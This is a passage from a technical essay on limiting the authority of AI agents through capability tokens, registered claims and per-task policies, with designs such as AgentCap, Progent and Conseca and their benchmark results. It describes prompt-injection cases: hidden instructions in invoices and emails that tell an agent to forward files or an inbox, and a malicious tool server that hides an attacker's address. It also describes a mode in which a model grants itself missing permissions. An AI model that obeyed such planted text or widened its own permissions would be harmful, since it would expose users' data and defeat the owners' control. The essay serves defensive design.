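tool receives:    the reference to that file
```

A tool that takes a path must be able to open every file the model might name, just as `cp` does. If it takes a reference instead, it needs no access to the file system. The harness can then run it in a compartment or a WASI component, and an attacker who takes over the tool's code gets one invoice instead of 40,000 files. A hidden instruction to read `/finance/contracts.pdf` also fails, because the table has no such label. When the task ends, the harness can revoke all four references with one membrane.

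The model never holds a reference. It produces text, which is plain data in Miller's sense, so anyone can copy or guess it. A label in that text has an effect only because the harness looks it up in a table, much as the kernel looks up a file descriptor. Each task needs its own table, because if Alice's and Bob's tasks shared one, a label would be just another name and the authority would be ambient again.

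Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) proposes something similar for messages between agents and servers. The agent requests access to certain files for one task, and the server returns an identifier such as `cap_7f3a9b`, which the agent must include in each tool call. The server can keep the details in its own table. The call still includes a file path, so the server has to check that the identifier covers that path.

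The model can still choose the wrong entry in the table, and the harness cannot determine from the label whether the user's request or a sentence in `invoice-1` led to that choice.

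## Registered claims: what they contain and how they are checked

A registered claim determines which references a harness puts in its table, such as three invoices and Dana's address and nothing else. Someone entitled to give access enters the claim beforehand. "Registered claim" is a working term, and designers of similar systems use "grants", "permissions", "mandates" or "capability tokens".

### What a claim contains

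The claim for the message to Dana could have nine fields:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who may act | The assistant, in task 31 only |
| Operation | What it may do | Send mail |
| Object | What it may act on | dana.reyes@example.com |
| Limits on arguments | Which other values the call may contain | No attachments, at most 200 characters |
| Purpose | What the permission is for | Report the March total |
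| Expiry | When the permission ends | 18:00 today |
| Budget | How often the subject may use it | Once |
| Issuer | Who gave the permission | The user |
| Version | Which edition of the claim and of the tool it applies to | Claim 1, mail tool 2.3 |

The whole task needs four claims:

```
1  read       /finance/march/invoice-1.pdf    at most 3 times
2  read       /finance/march/invoice-2.pdf    at most 3 times
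3  read       /finance/march/invoice-3.pdf    at most 3 times
4  send mail  dana.reyes@example.com          once, no attachments,

at most 200 characters

all four:  assistant, task 31; purpose "report the March total";
           until 18:00; issued by the user; version 1
```

The ban on attachments and the 200-character limit make it difficult to send Dana a whole invoice, but a supplier's bank details would still fit, since an international bank account number has at most 34 characters. A stricter claim could allow only a number, but then the assistant could not tell Dana that one invoice was missing.

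Purpose is the hardest field to check, because a call to send mail looks the same whatever it is for. The version is easier to check. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, propose storing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of a tool's definition when the user approves it, then checking the current definition against that hash before every call. They have not built their system, and they acknowledge that a server can change what a tool does without changing its definition.

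### Requests, manifests, roles and JSON Web Tokens

An agent's statement that it needs the finance folder is only a request, because the agent is not entitled to grant itself access. Software can blur the difference between requesting access and granting it. In *AC4A*, Sharma and Grossman (2026) describe an access-control system for agents with a "YOLO" mode, in which a language model works out which permission a refused call lacked and adds it without asking anyone. They warn that this mode offers no security beyond a log of what the model added.

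A tool's manifest is its maker's description of what the tool does and which permissions it needs. The maker of a mail tool can state that the tool needs to send mail, but only the mailbox's owner can allow it to email Dana.

A role, such as "finance assistant", is a named set of permissions that an administrator gives to everyone in the same position. It usually outlasts any single task, so an assistant given that role to work on the March invoices could also read the April ones.

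The phrase "registered claim" also has an unrelated meaning in JSON Web Tokens. A JSON Web Token is a piece of text, usually signed, that programs use to pass on statements about a user or a session. Its standard, RFC 7519, calls each statement a "claim" and reserves seven "registered claim names", including "iss" for the issuer, "sub" for the subject and "exp" for the expiry time. None of the seven specifies an operation, but a token can still carry a complete grant if its issuer adds fields for the operation, the object and the other limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends one more field, "act", which identifies the agent acting on the user's behalf. Without it, the agent's actions often look the same as the user's in a log.

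### From registration to expiry

Claim 4 would go through these steps:

1. The harness shows the user the proposed claim. The user confirms it, and the register stores it with a number.
2. The assistant calls the mail tool with Dana's address, the text and the claim's number.
3. The enforcement point checks that the claim is still valid and unused, and that the address and text are within its limits.
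4. It marks the claim as used, records the decision and lets the message go.
5. If the assistant never sends the message, the claim expires at 18:00. The record remains, but it no longer permits anything.

A record that someone approved an action is not enough to permit it, because the action may change after approval. For example, an assistant might change the text of a message five minutes after the system approves it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the decision from the grant. A decision applies to one complete action with every argument filled in, and only a verified "allow" decision can lead to a grant. The grant starts as "issued" and permanently becomes "consumed", "expired" or "revoked".

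In a test with simulated money transfers, 32 attempts to use the same grant arrived at once in each of 100 trials, and exactly one succeeded each time. The test used a single store in one computer's memory. Counting uses correctly would be harder in a system that spreads its register over several machines.

### Looking a claim up and presenting it

Suppose the assistant is working on two tasks for the same user. It must send Dana the total of three invoices and send a supplier a purchase order. The register holds claims to read the invoices and the order, and to write to Dana and the supplier.

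The enforcement point could look up the claims under the assistant's identity:

```
send_mail(to = supplier, text = ...)
```

The checker searches all the assistant's claims, finds one for the supplier and allows the call. The assistant can combine four files with two recipients in 4 × 2 = 8 ways, but the tasks need only 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. If the supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the other two suppliers' invoices, the reading and the sending each match a claim, so both are allowed. Eight combinations are far fewer than 80 million, but this is still ambient authority.

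Alternatively, the assistant could have to present a token with each request:

```
send_mail(to = supplier, text = ..., token = "c-7f21")
```

The harness gives each task only its own tokens, and each token identifies the object it applies to. While the assistant works on the invoices, it has no token for writing to the supplier, so the hidden instruction fails. This depends on keeping the tasks apart, because if the same conversation contained both sets of tokens, the model could choose the wrong token.

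How the assistant gets its tokens also matters. If a service issues a token to any agent that asks and has a matching claim, the lookup still happens, just earlier, when the token is issued.

### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a detailed design for agents that use MCP tools. The model proposes a tool call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools sends the proposal to a policy engine, which either refuses or issues a short-lived token. A separate gateway checks the token and forwards the call.

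The token is a signed JSON Web Token with 13 fields:

| Subject matter | Fields |
|---|---|
| Who is acting, and why | Agent, session, declared intent |
| What the token permits | Action, resource |
| How long and how often | Time of issue, expiry, number of calls |
| Conditions at the time of issue | Trust score, required earlier permissions, forbidden combinations |
| Record-keeping | Token number, reference to the audit record |

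The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. The system has not already cut the agent off for suspicious behaviour.
2. The requested permission is in the policy's catalogue.
3. Protected arguments come from acceptable sources.
4. The policy allows the declared intent for this permission.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens, in the same session, for everything that must come first.
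7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from that session.

In the sample policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The gateway then verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked and that some of its budget remains. It also confirms that the right agent is presenting the token for the right action and resource.

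The model supplies the intent, so a manipulated model can declare "pay bill" for a transfer to an attacker. The argument-provenance rule in condition 3 is meant to catch this. The policy's author marks some sources as trusted, such as the user's instruction, and others as untrusted, such as free text in a document. The author also lists the arguments that need protection, such as a payment's recipient. The engine refuses a protected argument if its value appears only in untrusted sources. The assistant may therefore write to Dana at an address the user typed, even if the same address appears in an invoice.

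This rule works poorly for ordinary bills. A user who asks an agent to pay a bill usually doesn't give the account number, so the agent has to read it from the bill. The author can mark that field as untrusted, which blocks the payment, or as trusted, which lets an attacker choose the recipient by forging a bill. The rule also accepts a wrong recipient if it comes from a trusted source. This weakness let all 50 attacks through in the test by Ameur and colleagues.

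By default, an agent's trust score starts at 0.8, and each anomaly, including a refusal, multiplies it by 0.7. Each normal outcome closes 1 per cent of the remaining gap to 1. One refusal therefore lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to the 0.8 that the bank policy requires for payments. Three anomalies lower it to 0.274, below the level at which the system cuts the agent off. This limits an attacker's attempts, but an innocent mistake could also stop an agent from paying bills for a long time. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings and report that a legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, but this tests the risk only lightly.

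AgentCap's tokens make less difference than they seem to under the test for ambient authority, because the model never selects a permission. The model specifies a tool, its arguments and an intent, and the wrapper obtains a token if the conditions hold. Those conditions provide most of the protection against prompt injection. The tokens matter more when one agent passes work to another.

### What the AgentCap tests found

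Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao used two benchmarks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that agents read. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks in banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, and the researchers built 51 attack-free cases from its user tasks. They ran two OpenAI models with and without AgentCap:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attacks |
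|---|---|---|---:|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. The drop in attacks on AgentDojo is probably too large to be due to chance. The effect on ordinary work is less certain, because only three, seven, six and three tasks were lost without attacks. Another run could change the order of these losses.

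The policies could have had gaps despite the two zeros. Some of the attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy did not protect, or values from fields that nobody had labelled. Others only tried to change the model's written answer, which checks on tool calls cannot prevent. The researchers wrote one policy per AgentDojo domain, so the same gaps were presumably there when GPT-5.4 scored zero. GPT-5.4 may not have attempted the calls that the checks would have allowed.

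AgentCap also did better on AgentDojo than Progent, a defence in which the model writes the policy for each task. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35 per cent of tasks without attacks and 74.88 per cent under attack, compared with 68.04 and 59.64 per cent for Progent. AgentCap let fewer attacks succeed as well. But its designers wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's tool descriptions and user tasks, so the results for ordinary work come from policies written with knowledge of what users would ask for. The designers froze the policies before testing and included no rules against particular attacks, which makes the security results more credible.

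Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since issuing a token took a median of 66.9 microseconds and checking it took 79.9. Writing a consistent policy was harder. An automatic check of a customer-service policy showed that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because the rule on what had to happen first conflicted with the rule on forbidden combinations.

### Passing a claim on in a narrower form

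An assistant may give part of its work to a helper agent. AgentCap lets it derive a token for the helper if the new token satisfies these conditions, where the marked letters belong to the helper's token:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When a holder passes a permission on, the action *a* and the resource *r* stay the same. The budget *b* and the expiry time *e* may not increase, and the depth *d*, the number of further times the permission may be passed on, must fall. For example, if the assistant can read the March folder up to ten times until 18:00 with a depth of 2, it could let a helper read it up to four times until 17:00 with a depth of 1. The helper could then pass the permission on once, with a depth of 0.

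These conditions prevent a helper from gaining more access than the assistant had, but they let the assistant limit only how long and how often the helper can use that access. Because r′ must equal r, an assistant with a token for the whole folder cannot give its helper access to just one invoice.

Macaroons, a kind of token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, do allow this. A holder can add any restriction that the server knows how to check. The method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the right key can compute:

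```
s0 = MAC(server's secret key, token number)
s1 = MAC(s0, "only invoice-1.pdf")
s2 = MAC(s1, "until 17:00")
```

The assistant receives s0 and computes s1 and s2 without contacting the server. It gives the helper the token number, both restrictions and s2. The helper can add another restriction by computing s3, but it can't remove "until 17:00" because it doesn't have s1 and can't compute it from s2. The server knows the secret key, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the result.

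South contrasts this with token exchange, in which the assistant asks a central server for a narrower token each time. That adds delay but makes revocation simpler. When holders narrow tokens themselves, there is no clear way to make a revocation reach everyone further down the chain at once. The seL4 kernel can delete every derived capability because it keeps them all in its own tables, whereas nobody has a complete list of the Macaroons that holders have made. AgentCap can check for revocation at every link because all calls go through its gateway.

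Since revocation may arrive late, South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows. That bounds the damage only if every place that accepts the token shares the same count.

### Two buyers and one purchase

Suppose a user allows an agent to buy one item. The agent asks two helpers to look for it and permits each to buy one. Each helper stays within its limit, yet together they can buy two. Zhou and Zhang use this case to show that separate limits do not preserve a shared one. AgentCap's condition b′ ≤ b cannot prevent the extra purchase alone, because it compares each helper's budget with the agent's separately, and 1 ≤ 1 holds both times. The system also has to keep total purchases and reservations within the original budget.

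A helper should reserve an item in a shared record before buying it. The system must check the remaining quantity and reserve the item in one indivisible step, or two helpers could both see that one is left and both take it.

Retries can also break the limit. If a purchase times out, the shop may have completed it even though the agent received no confirmation. An idempotency key, like the one ScopeGate requires, lets the shop ignore duplicates if every attempt carries the same key. A conventional program repeats the same request, but an agent may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or trying another shop. Zhou and Zhang point out that these new attempts don't carry the old key.

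The user might also withdraw permission while the request is pending. If the agent has not sent the request yet, the enforcement point can refuse it. If the shop already has the request, cancelling the agent's token will not stop the order; only the shop can. When nobody knows whether the purchase went through, revocation can block another attempt but cannot show whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the item reserved until the shop confirms the outcome.

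Wu and colleagues tested a simpler version of this conflict by trying to use and revoke the same grant at the same time. All 100 trials ended in one of the allowed final states. This shows that their store can resolve the race consistently before an action takes effect, but that doesn't help once a payment has been sent.

### Things the agent acquires along the way

An agent may obtain something during its work that no claim mentions, such as an account, a password or a rented server. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task in which an agent may spend 20 dollars on one isolated server with read-only permission. The provider delivers a server at the right price, but it comes with an administrator's credential and access to outside networks. The purchase passes every check, even though it gives the agent authority that nobody meant to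 grant.

In this design, a broker first quarantines the new resource so that the agent cannot use it. The broker checks the provider's records to find out what the resource actually permits, then decides separately whether the task may use it. If so, the broker gives the agent a handle and keeps the credential.

A spending limit cannot replace this decision. An agent with permission for one helper could enrol four free ones under different names. A credential that came with a purchase can also keep working after the purchase is refunded.

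Zhu and Wang tested the design on sequences of events they had prepared, and it accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The design assumes that the provider's records are authentic and complete enough to show what a resource can do. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, the resource stays in quarantine, so agents using this design would be unable to use the services of a provider that publishes too little.

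### Limits that get lost in translation

A correct claim can still fail if the service that acts on it receives less information than the claim contains. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail without specifying either. The mail service would accept this credential and deliver any message to anyone.

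Zhou and Zhang state the condition that this system violates:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Everything the running system allows must be something the approved policy, P, permits. M(P) stands for the credentials and rules that implement P, and ℰ(M(P)) is the set of all effects they allow. The function α expresses these effects in the policy's terms so that they can be compared with ⟦P⟧, the set of effects P permits.

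For the message to Dana, ⟦P⟧ contains short messages to one address. A credential for sending mail also lets the agent send the staff contracts to the supplier. That action is outside ⟦P⟧, so the condition fails. A system that blocked all mail would satisfy the condition, because the empty set is a subset of every set. The condition protects the user's limits but does not guarantee that the agent can do its job.

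AgentCap's payment token loses its limit on the recipient in the same way. The token specifies the bank's transfers but has no recipient field. The policy engine checks the recipient before issuing the token, so the limit holds only if the trusted wrapper forwards exactly the call that the engine checked.

To apply the condition, someone has to know what each call really does. In AC4A, every application supplies a permission function for this. It takes a call with its actual arguments and returns the permissions that would be sufficient:

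```
get_calendar_events(1 January to 15 February 2026)
needed:     read January 2026, read February 2026
granted:    read January 2026
remaining:  read February 2026     → refuse
```

This function rounds the 46 days up to two whole months, which is safe but requires more access than the call uses. AC4A subtracts each granted permission from what the call needs and allows the call only if nothing remains. Otherwise, it shows the user what remains so they know which permission to add. The permissions belong to the agent and AC4A looks them up, so authority within them is still ambient.

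A mistake in the other direction is dangerous. If the function reports that the call needs only January, AC4A lets the agent read half of February as well and has no independent way to detect the error. Sharma and Grossman give an example function for a calendar that looks for words such as "create" or "edit" in the call's name and otherwise assumes the operation is "read". A call that deleted events would need only read permission if its name contained none of those words.

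AC4A also controls agents that use a web browser, by hiding the parts of a page they lack permission to see. Here it allows access by default, because a page can have thousands of parts and most are headings or menus. Any part that nobody has linked to a permission stays visible. If a redesign adds a panel of private notes, agents can read it until someone links the panel to a permission.

### What MCP requires for each tool

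The July 2026 version of MCP controls access mainly at the server level. That version was still current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Under it, a server that runs as a local program and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead. Calls to such a server therefore still rely on ambient authority.

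When a server uses the web-based rules, the client must say which server it wants a token for and include the token in every request. The server must refuse tokens meant for other servers. This stops one server from reusing a client's token at another.

Permissions within a server are labels called scopes, such as `files:read`. A server should tell the client which scopes a request needs, and it may determine them from the request's arguments, so a careful developer could require a different scope for each folder. But the rules do not require a separate scope for each tool, let alone for each file or recipient. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the July changes as refinements that add no fundamentally new authorization concepts.

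Scopes also tend to accumulate. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a scope, the client should normally ask for a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. An assistant that needs `files:write` once will usually keep it for the rest of the session. If the servers in the invoice example offered only `files:read` and a similar scope for sending mail, the assistant could follow every rule and still have access to all 80 million combinations of file and recipient.

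## Writing claims for tasks that are not known in advance

Premise 3 is that people can write the claims a task needs. This was easy for the message to Dana because the user knew which invoices and recipient it involved. Often the agent discovers such details only as it works.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email titled "TODOs for the week". Before the agent reads the email, the only operation it is known to need is searching for it. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent now needs permission to read mail, look up the account and post a message. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which would require permission to send mail. Both the legitimate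 request and the harmful one reach the agent as text in an email.

### How small omissions add up

As an illustration, suppose a task needs 50 operations, and whoever writes the claims has a 2 per cent chance of leaving out each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one needed operation is missing is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

About 64 per cent of such tasks would be wrongly refused at least one operation. For tasks with only four operations, the rate is about 8 per cent. To reduce the rate to 5 per cent for tasks with 50 operations, the writer could leave out only about one operation in a thousand.

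Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. Someone who forgets a folder leaves out every file in it, so the same number of omissions would affect fewer tasks. An agent may also be able to complete a task after a refusal by finding another route. Even so, 98 per cent accuracy on each operation is not enough for long tasks. Broader claims reduce omissions but also allow operations the task does not need.

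### Rules written by hand

An administrator can write rules in advance for a whole kind of work, but Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue in *Contextual Agent Security* that nobody can foresee every context, so the same rule will be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others. For example, deleting emails is appropriate when the user wants to clear out junk but not when the user wants a summary.

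Without any policy, an agent given 20 file and email tasks completed an average of 14.0 over five runs. Under a fixed policy that banned all changes, it completed none, because every task required writing something. Under a fixed policy that banned only deletion, it completed an average of 12.2, but it still obeyed an instruction in a planted email to forward messages about security flaws.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) looked for gaps in a written policy that set the maximum permissions, out of 15, for each of six departments in a fictional company. A language model generated 600 realistic work requests, and a separate pass labelled the permissions each one needed. The first check found 46 cases in which a request needed a permission that its department lacked. Noyan reduced these to 3 by revising the policy and the requests together, so the lower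 figure does not measure how often the policy would fail on other requests.

### Policies written from trusted context

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, a language model writes a new policy for each request before the agent starts work. Its input is the request, the tools' documentation and whatever context the developer trusts. In the prototype, the trusted context includes email addresses and file names but not the contents of messages. Ordinary software then checks each of the agent's commands against the policy.

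For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy looks roughly like this:

```
send_email:    sender contains "alice"
               recipient contains "@work.com"
               subject contains "urgent"
delete_email:  never
```

The model also writes a reason for each rule so that a person can check it, which requires care. For example, the recipient rule as printed accepts "@work.com" anywhere in an address, so `eve@work.com.example.net` would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that the pattern language they used is complex and suggest a simpler one.

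With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, about as many as under the policy that banned only deletion. Conseca also blocked the planted forwarding instruction in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Some policies blocked steps that were convenient but not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it, and the simple agent could not find another way to do the task. The result is encouraging for ordinary work, but a test with a single planted email provides little evidence of security.

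Conseca has difficulty with requests such as "carry out the tasks in my manager's email". The model that writes the policy is not allowed to read the email, so it cannot determine which actions to allow. The developer could trust more of the context, but an attacker might then be able to influence that model. Even trusting file names carries some risk, because a supplier can choose the name of an attachment.

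*Beyond OAuth* (2026) also derives permissions from the wording of the user's request. Its system, PAuth, would permit only a transfer of 100 dollars to Bob, whereas a scope in OAuth, the usual web standard for giving one service access to another, would permit transfers in general. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated request may include more than the user intended. That could happen if the user pasted a stranger's email into the request.

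### Policies that change during the run

Progent, which AgentCap's designers compared with their own system, also begins with a policy that a model writes from the user's request. It then revises the policy as the agent learns more:

1. After a tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result.
2. If a change seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
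3. A solver, a program that settles logical questions automatically, compares the new policy with the old one.
4. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused, it takes effect immediately. Otherwise, it needs approval.

A proposed policy P′ can replace the current policy P without approval only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

where A(P) is the set of all tool calls that P allows. Replacing one recipient with another counts as an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one refused. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if planted text has misled the model.

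Shi and colleagues tested several settings on the AgentDojo benchmark, using GPT-4o both as the agent and as the policy writer:

| Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with automatic approval of every expansion | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

With automatic approval, every proposed policy takes effect, so the 1.0 per cent mainly measures how seldom GPT-4o wrote a policy that let an attack through and is only weak evidence about the solver. Shi and colleagues also tried three kinds of attack aimed at the policy writer, which raised the figure only slightly. On a second benchmark, ASB, automatic approval reduced the attack success rate from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled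 those of legitimate ones.

The zero result assumes a careful reviewer who never allows payments to unrestricted recipients and rejects malicious addresses. Ordinary users may make worse decisions.

Only 6 per cent of the updates were expansions, probably in part because a fixed policy in the test already allowed all non-sensitive tools that only read data. An agent that had to ask before reading each new file would produce more expansions.

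### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, start from the agent's plan. They arrange permissions in a hierarchy, in which a broad permission such as "manage mail" includes narrower ones such as "read mail". An optimiser then looks for the cheapest set of permissions that covers every call in the plan. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

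minimise c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is 1 if the system grants permission j and 0 otherwise, and cⱼ is the penalty the designers assign to that permission. At least one granted permission must cover each call in the plan.

Suppose "read mail" has a penalty of 2, "send mail" has a penalty of 3 and "manage mail" has a penalty of 10. For a plan that reads and sends mail, the optimiser chooses the two narrow permissions, with a total penalty of 5. If "manage mail" had a penalty of only 4, the optimiser would choose that instead and allow deletion as well, so the quality of the result depends on how well the penalties are set.

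There may also be more than one best answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope does not discuss this possibility. For example, an agent might find a colleague's address by reading either the user's calendar or contacts. Neither permission includes the other, so whoever sets the costs decides which data the agent sees.

The optimiser will not leave out a call that appears in the plan, but it cannot add one that the planner missed. It also does not check the plan's purpose. If the assistant made its plan after reading the supplier's hidden instruction, the plan might include mailing the staff contracts, and the optimiser would find the smallest set of permissions for doing so.

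### Policies derived from a tool's code

A tool's code is available before anyone knows the task. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses an MCP server's source code to generate a manifest of the resources the server needs, such as files, network addresses and secrets. AgentBound then runs the server and blocks access to anything else.

The researchers collected 296 popular servers and sent 96 generated manifests to the servers' developers. The developers who responded judged 80.9 per cent of the manifests correct without changes. If a task used four servers and the errors were independent, all four manifests would be correct only about 43 per cent of the time (0.809⁴). Developers are more likely to notice a missing permission, which breaks their server, than an unnecessary one. Confinement added an average delay of only 0.6 milliseconds.

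One malicious server in the paper is described as a tool for looking up places on Google Maps, but it connects to a different network address, which it assembles from a list of character codes. A manifest that allows only Google's address blocks the connection. But a manifest generator that listed everything the code does would also include the attacker's address, so somebody has to compare the manifest with the server's stated purpose.

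Even a correct manifest has to cover every task the server might perform, so AgentBound can limit the damage from a bad tool but does not replace claims for the task.

### Predicting what the user would allow

Another approach is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues do this in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2026). Zhou and Zhang describe that work as learning a user's sharing preferences in different contexts. They also describe Janus, a system that first applies the user's standing rules and then passes undecided calls to an assistant that can consult the user.

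A prediction can supply something the request leaves out, such as that this user never shares salaries with suppliers. But the past choices behind a prediction are only evidence of what the user would say now. A prediction could count as a registered claim only if the user had authorised the predictor beforehand and set limits on what it may grant.

Noyan proposes predicting what the task needs instead of what the user prefers. A classifier separate from the agent reads the request and estimates which permissions the task requires. Granting a risky permission, such as reading a database, requires higher confidence than granting access to the company's internal wiki. The system then removes any permissions outside the department's maximum, along with dangerous combinations such as reading the database and sending external email. Noyan has published data for training the classifier but has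 not yet tested the full system.

### Should a model write its own limits?

The methods differ in who can widen the claims and in how an attacker's text might affect that decision:

| Method | Who or what can widen the claims | How untrusted text could influence this |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | The author of the rules | It cannot during a task |
| Conseca | The model that writes each policy | Through the request, or through context that the developer wrongly trusts |
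| Progent | The model proposes; an approver decides | Through tool results that mislead the model and then the approver |
| MiniScope | The planner, by adding calls to the plan | Through anything the planner has read |
| AgentBound | The manifest generator and its reviewers | Through the server's code |
| Prediction | The predictor, within any fixed maximum | Through the request or the context the predictor reads |

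In several of these methods, a language model writes some of the limits on a language model. This seems to defeat the purpose, because an attacker who can persuade a model to take a harmful action may also be able to persuade it to permit that action. AC4A's "YOLO" mode clearly has this problem, since a model adds whatever permission a refused call lacked.

It is weaker when the model sets the limits before it reads anything hostile. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents CapScope, a harness for coding agents that turns a predicted scope into the maximum authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available. Helper agents can then receive only authority within that maximum. Progent's result without updates supports this approach, since a policy fixed at the start cut successful attacks to 2.5 per cent. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark,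 where many requests state their goals clearly.

A person can also set a limit that no model can change. In Noyan's design, a misled classifier can grant at most what the department's limit allows. Shajari lets an agent's authority grow during a run when new evidence justifies it, but never beyond a limit that the person responsible has declared. These limits have to be broad enough to cover many tasks, so they are a weak defence within any single task. A finance department's limit would still cover the April invoices and probably every supplier's address.

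These replies deal with manipulation better than with misunderstanding. If a model takes "the March invoices" to mean the whole finance folder before it has read any hostile text, locking the policy early preserves the mistake. A policy locked early also cannot account for anything the agent could only have learned later.

### Resolving a choice or enlarging the grant

The agent can safely use information it learns later if that information fills in a detail the grant left open. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant with permission to send a report to a partner's authorised contact. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, but a document the assistant then retrieves contains an instruction to copy the report to Bob. Using the directory settles a choice within the grant, whereas sending Bob a copy would enlarge the grant and so needs approval from someone entitled to give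 it, however relevant the document is to the task.

A claim can therefore leave some details open. For example, a ToolFence rule can require Dana's address to come from the company directory. This makes premise 3 easier to meet, as long as the directory is accurate and the agent cannot edit it.

Progent's solver distinguishes policy changes that expand the set of allowed calls from those that don't, but it does not check whether a choice within the granted permissions is right. In the to-do example, an approved expansion first lets the agent send Slack messages to anyone. The agent then looks up the user's account, and the policy narrows to that one recipient. If an attacker could tamper with the lookup, a policy that narrowed to the attacker's account would also pass the solver's check, because it would still shrink the set of allowed calls.

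Restricting the form of an answer does not solve this problem either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a system that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer can still release confidential data, so the system has to check that the source is allowed to approve the release.

The user can give a source some authority in advance. For the request that is difficult for Conseca, the user could let the agent follow instructions in the manager's email that involve only reading files in one folder and replying to colleagues. The email then determines which of these allowed actions the agent takes. An instruction to pay a supplier would need separate approval.

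### Choosing a plan that needs less

Claims can fit a plan exactly and still allow more than the task needs. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records on the user's machine, and the other retrieves a larger set of records and sends it to an outside analysis service. If both reports are good enough, the task does not require the extra permissions in the second plan, but an optimiser given only that plan cannot detect this.

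Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend looking first for a plan π that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Π_q(g) is the set of plans that achieve the goal g to the required quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set that the agent already has. If the search finds no plan in Π_q(g) that needs only permissions in G, the system can ask for a specific additional permission, offer a more limited result, or ask the user to clarify the request.

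This makes incomplete claims less of a problem, because the agent can sometimes work around a gap. In the earlier illustration, suppose each of the 50 operations had one equally good substitute, also with an independent 2 per cent chance of being missing. An operation and its substitute would both be missing 0.04 per cent of the time, and the share of blocked tasks would fall from 64 per cent to about 2 per cent (1 − 0.9996⁵⁰). Few tasks offer a substitute for every step, but having substitutes for some steps would still help.

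Agents do not reliably choose the less powerful option on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privilege more than 30 per cent of the time. The paper argues that systems usually enforce privilege only when the agent acts, so the agent gets no information about it while planning. It proposes that agents weigh privilege as one factor when they plan.

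Sometimes no plan clearly requires less privilege than the others. One might read sensitive files locally, while another sends less sensitive files to an outside company. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that ToolPrivBench, a benchmark for this kind of choice, leaves out cases in which the difference in privilege is ambiguous. Its scores therefore cover only the easier comparisons. For the harder ones, Zhou and Zhang suggest keeping several adequate plans and stating what access each requires.

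### Letting the agent explore first

An agent may have to look around before it can make any plan. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising this exploration separately, since finding out what a plan requires may take less access than carrying it out. If the user does not know where the March invoices are, the grants could come in stages:

1. For ten minutes, the assistant may list the names and dates of files in the finance folder. It may not open the files or send anything.
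2. The assistant finds three files that look right and proposes claims for reading them and writing to Dana.
3. The user checks the proposal and registers the claims. The permission to explore ends.

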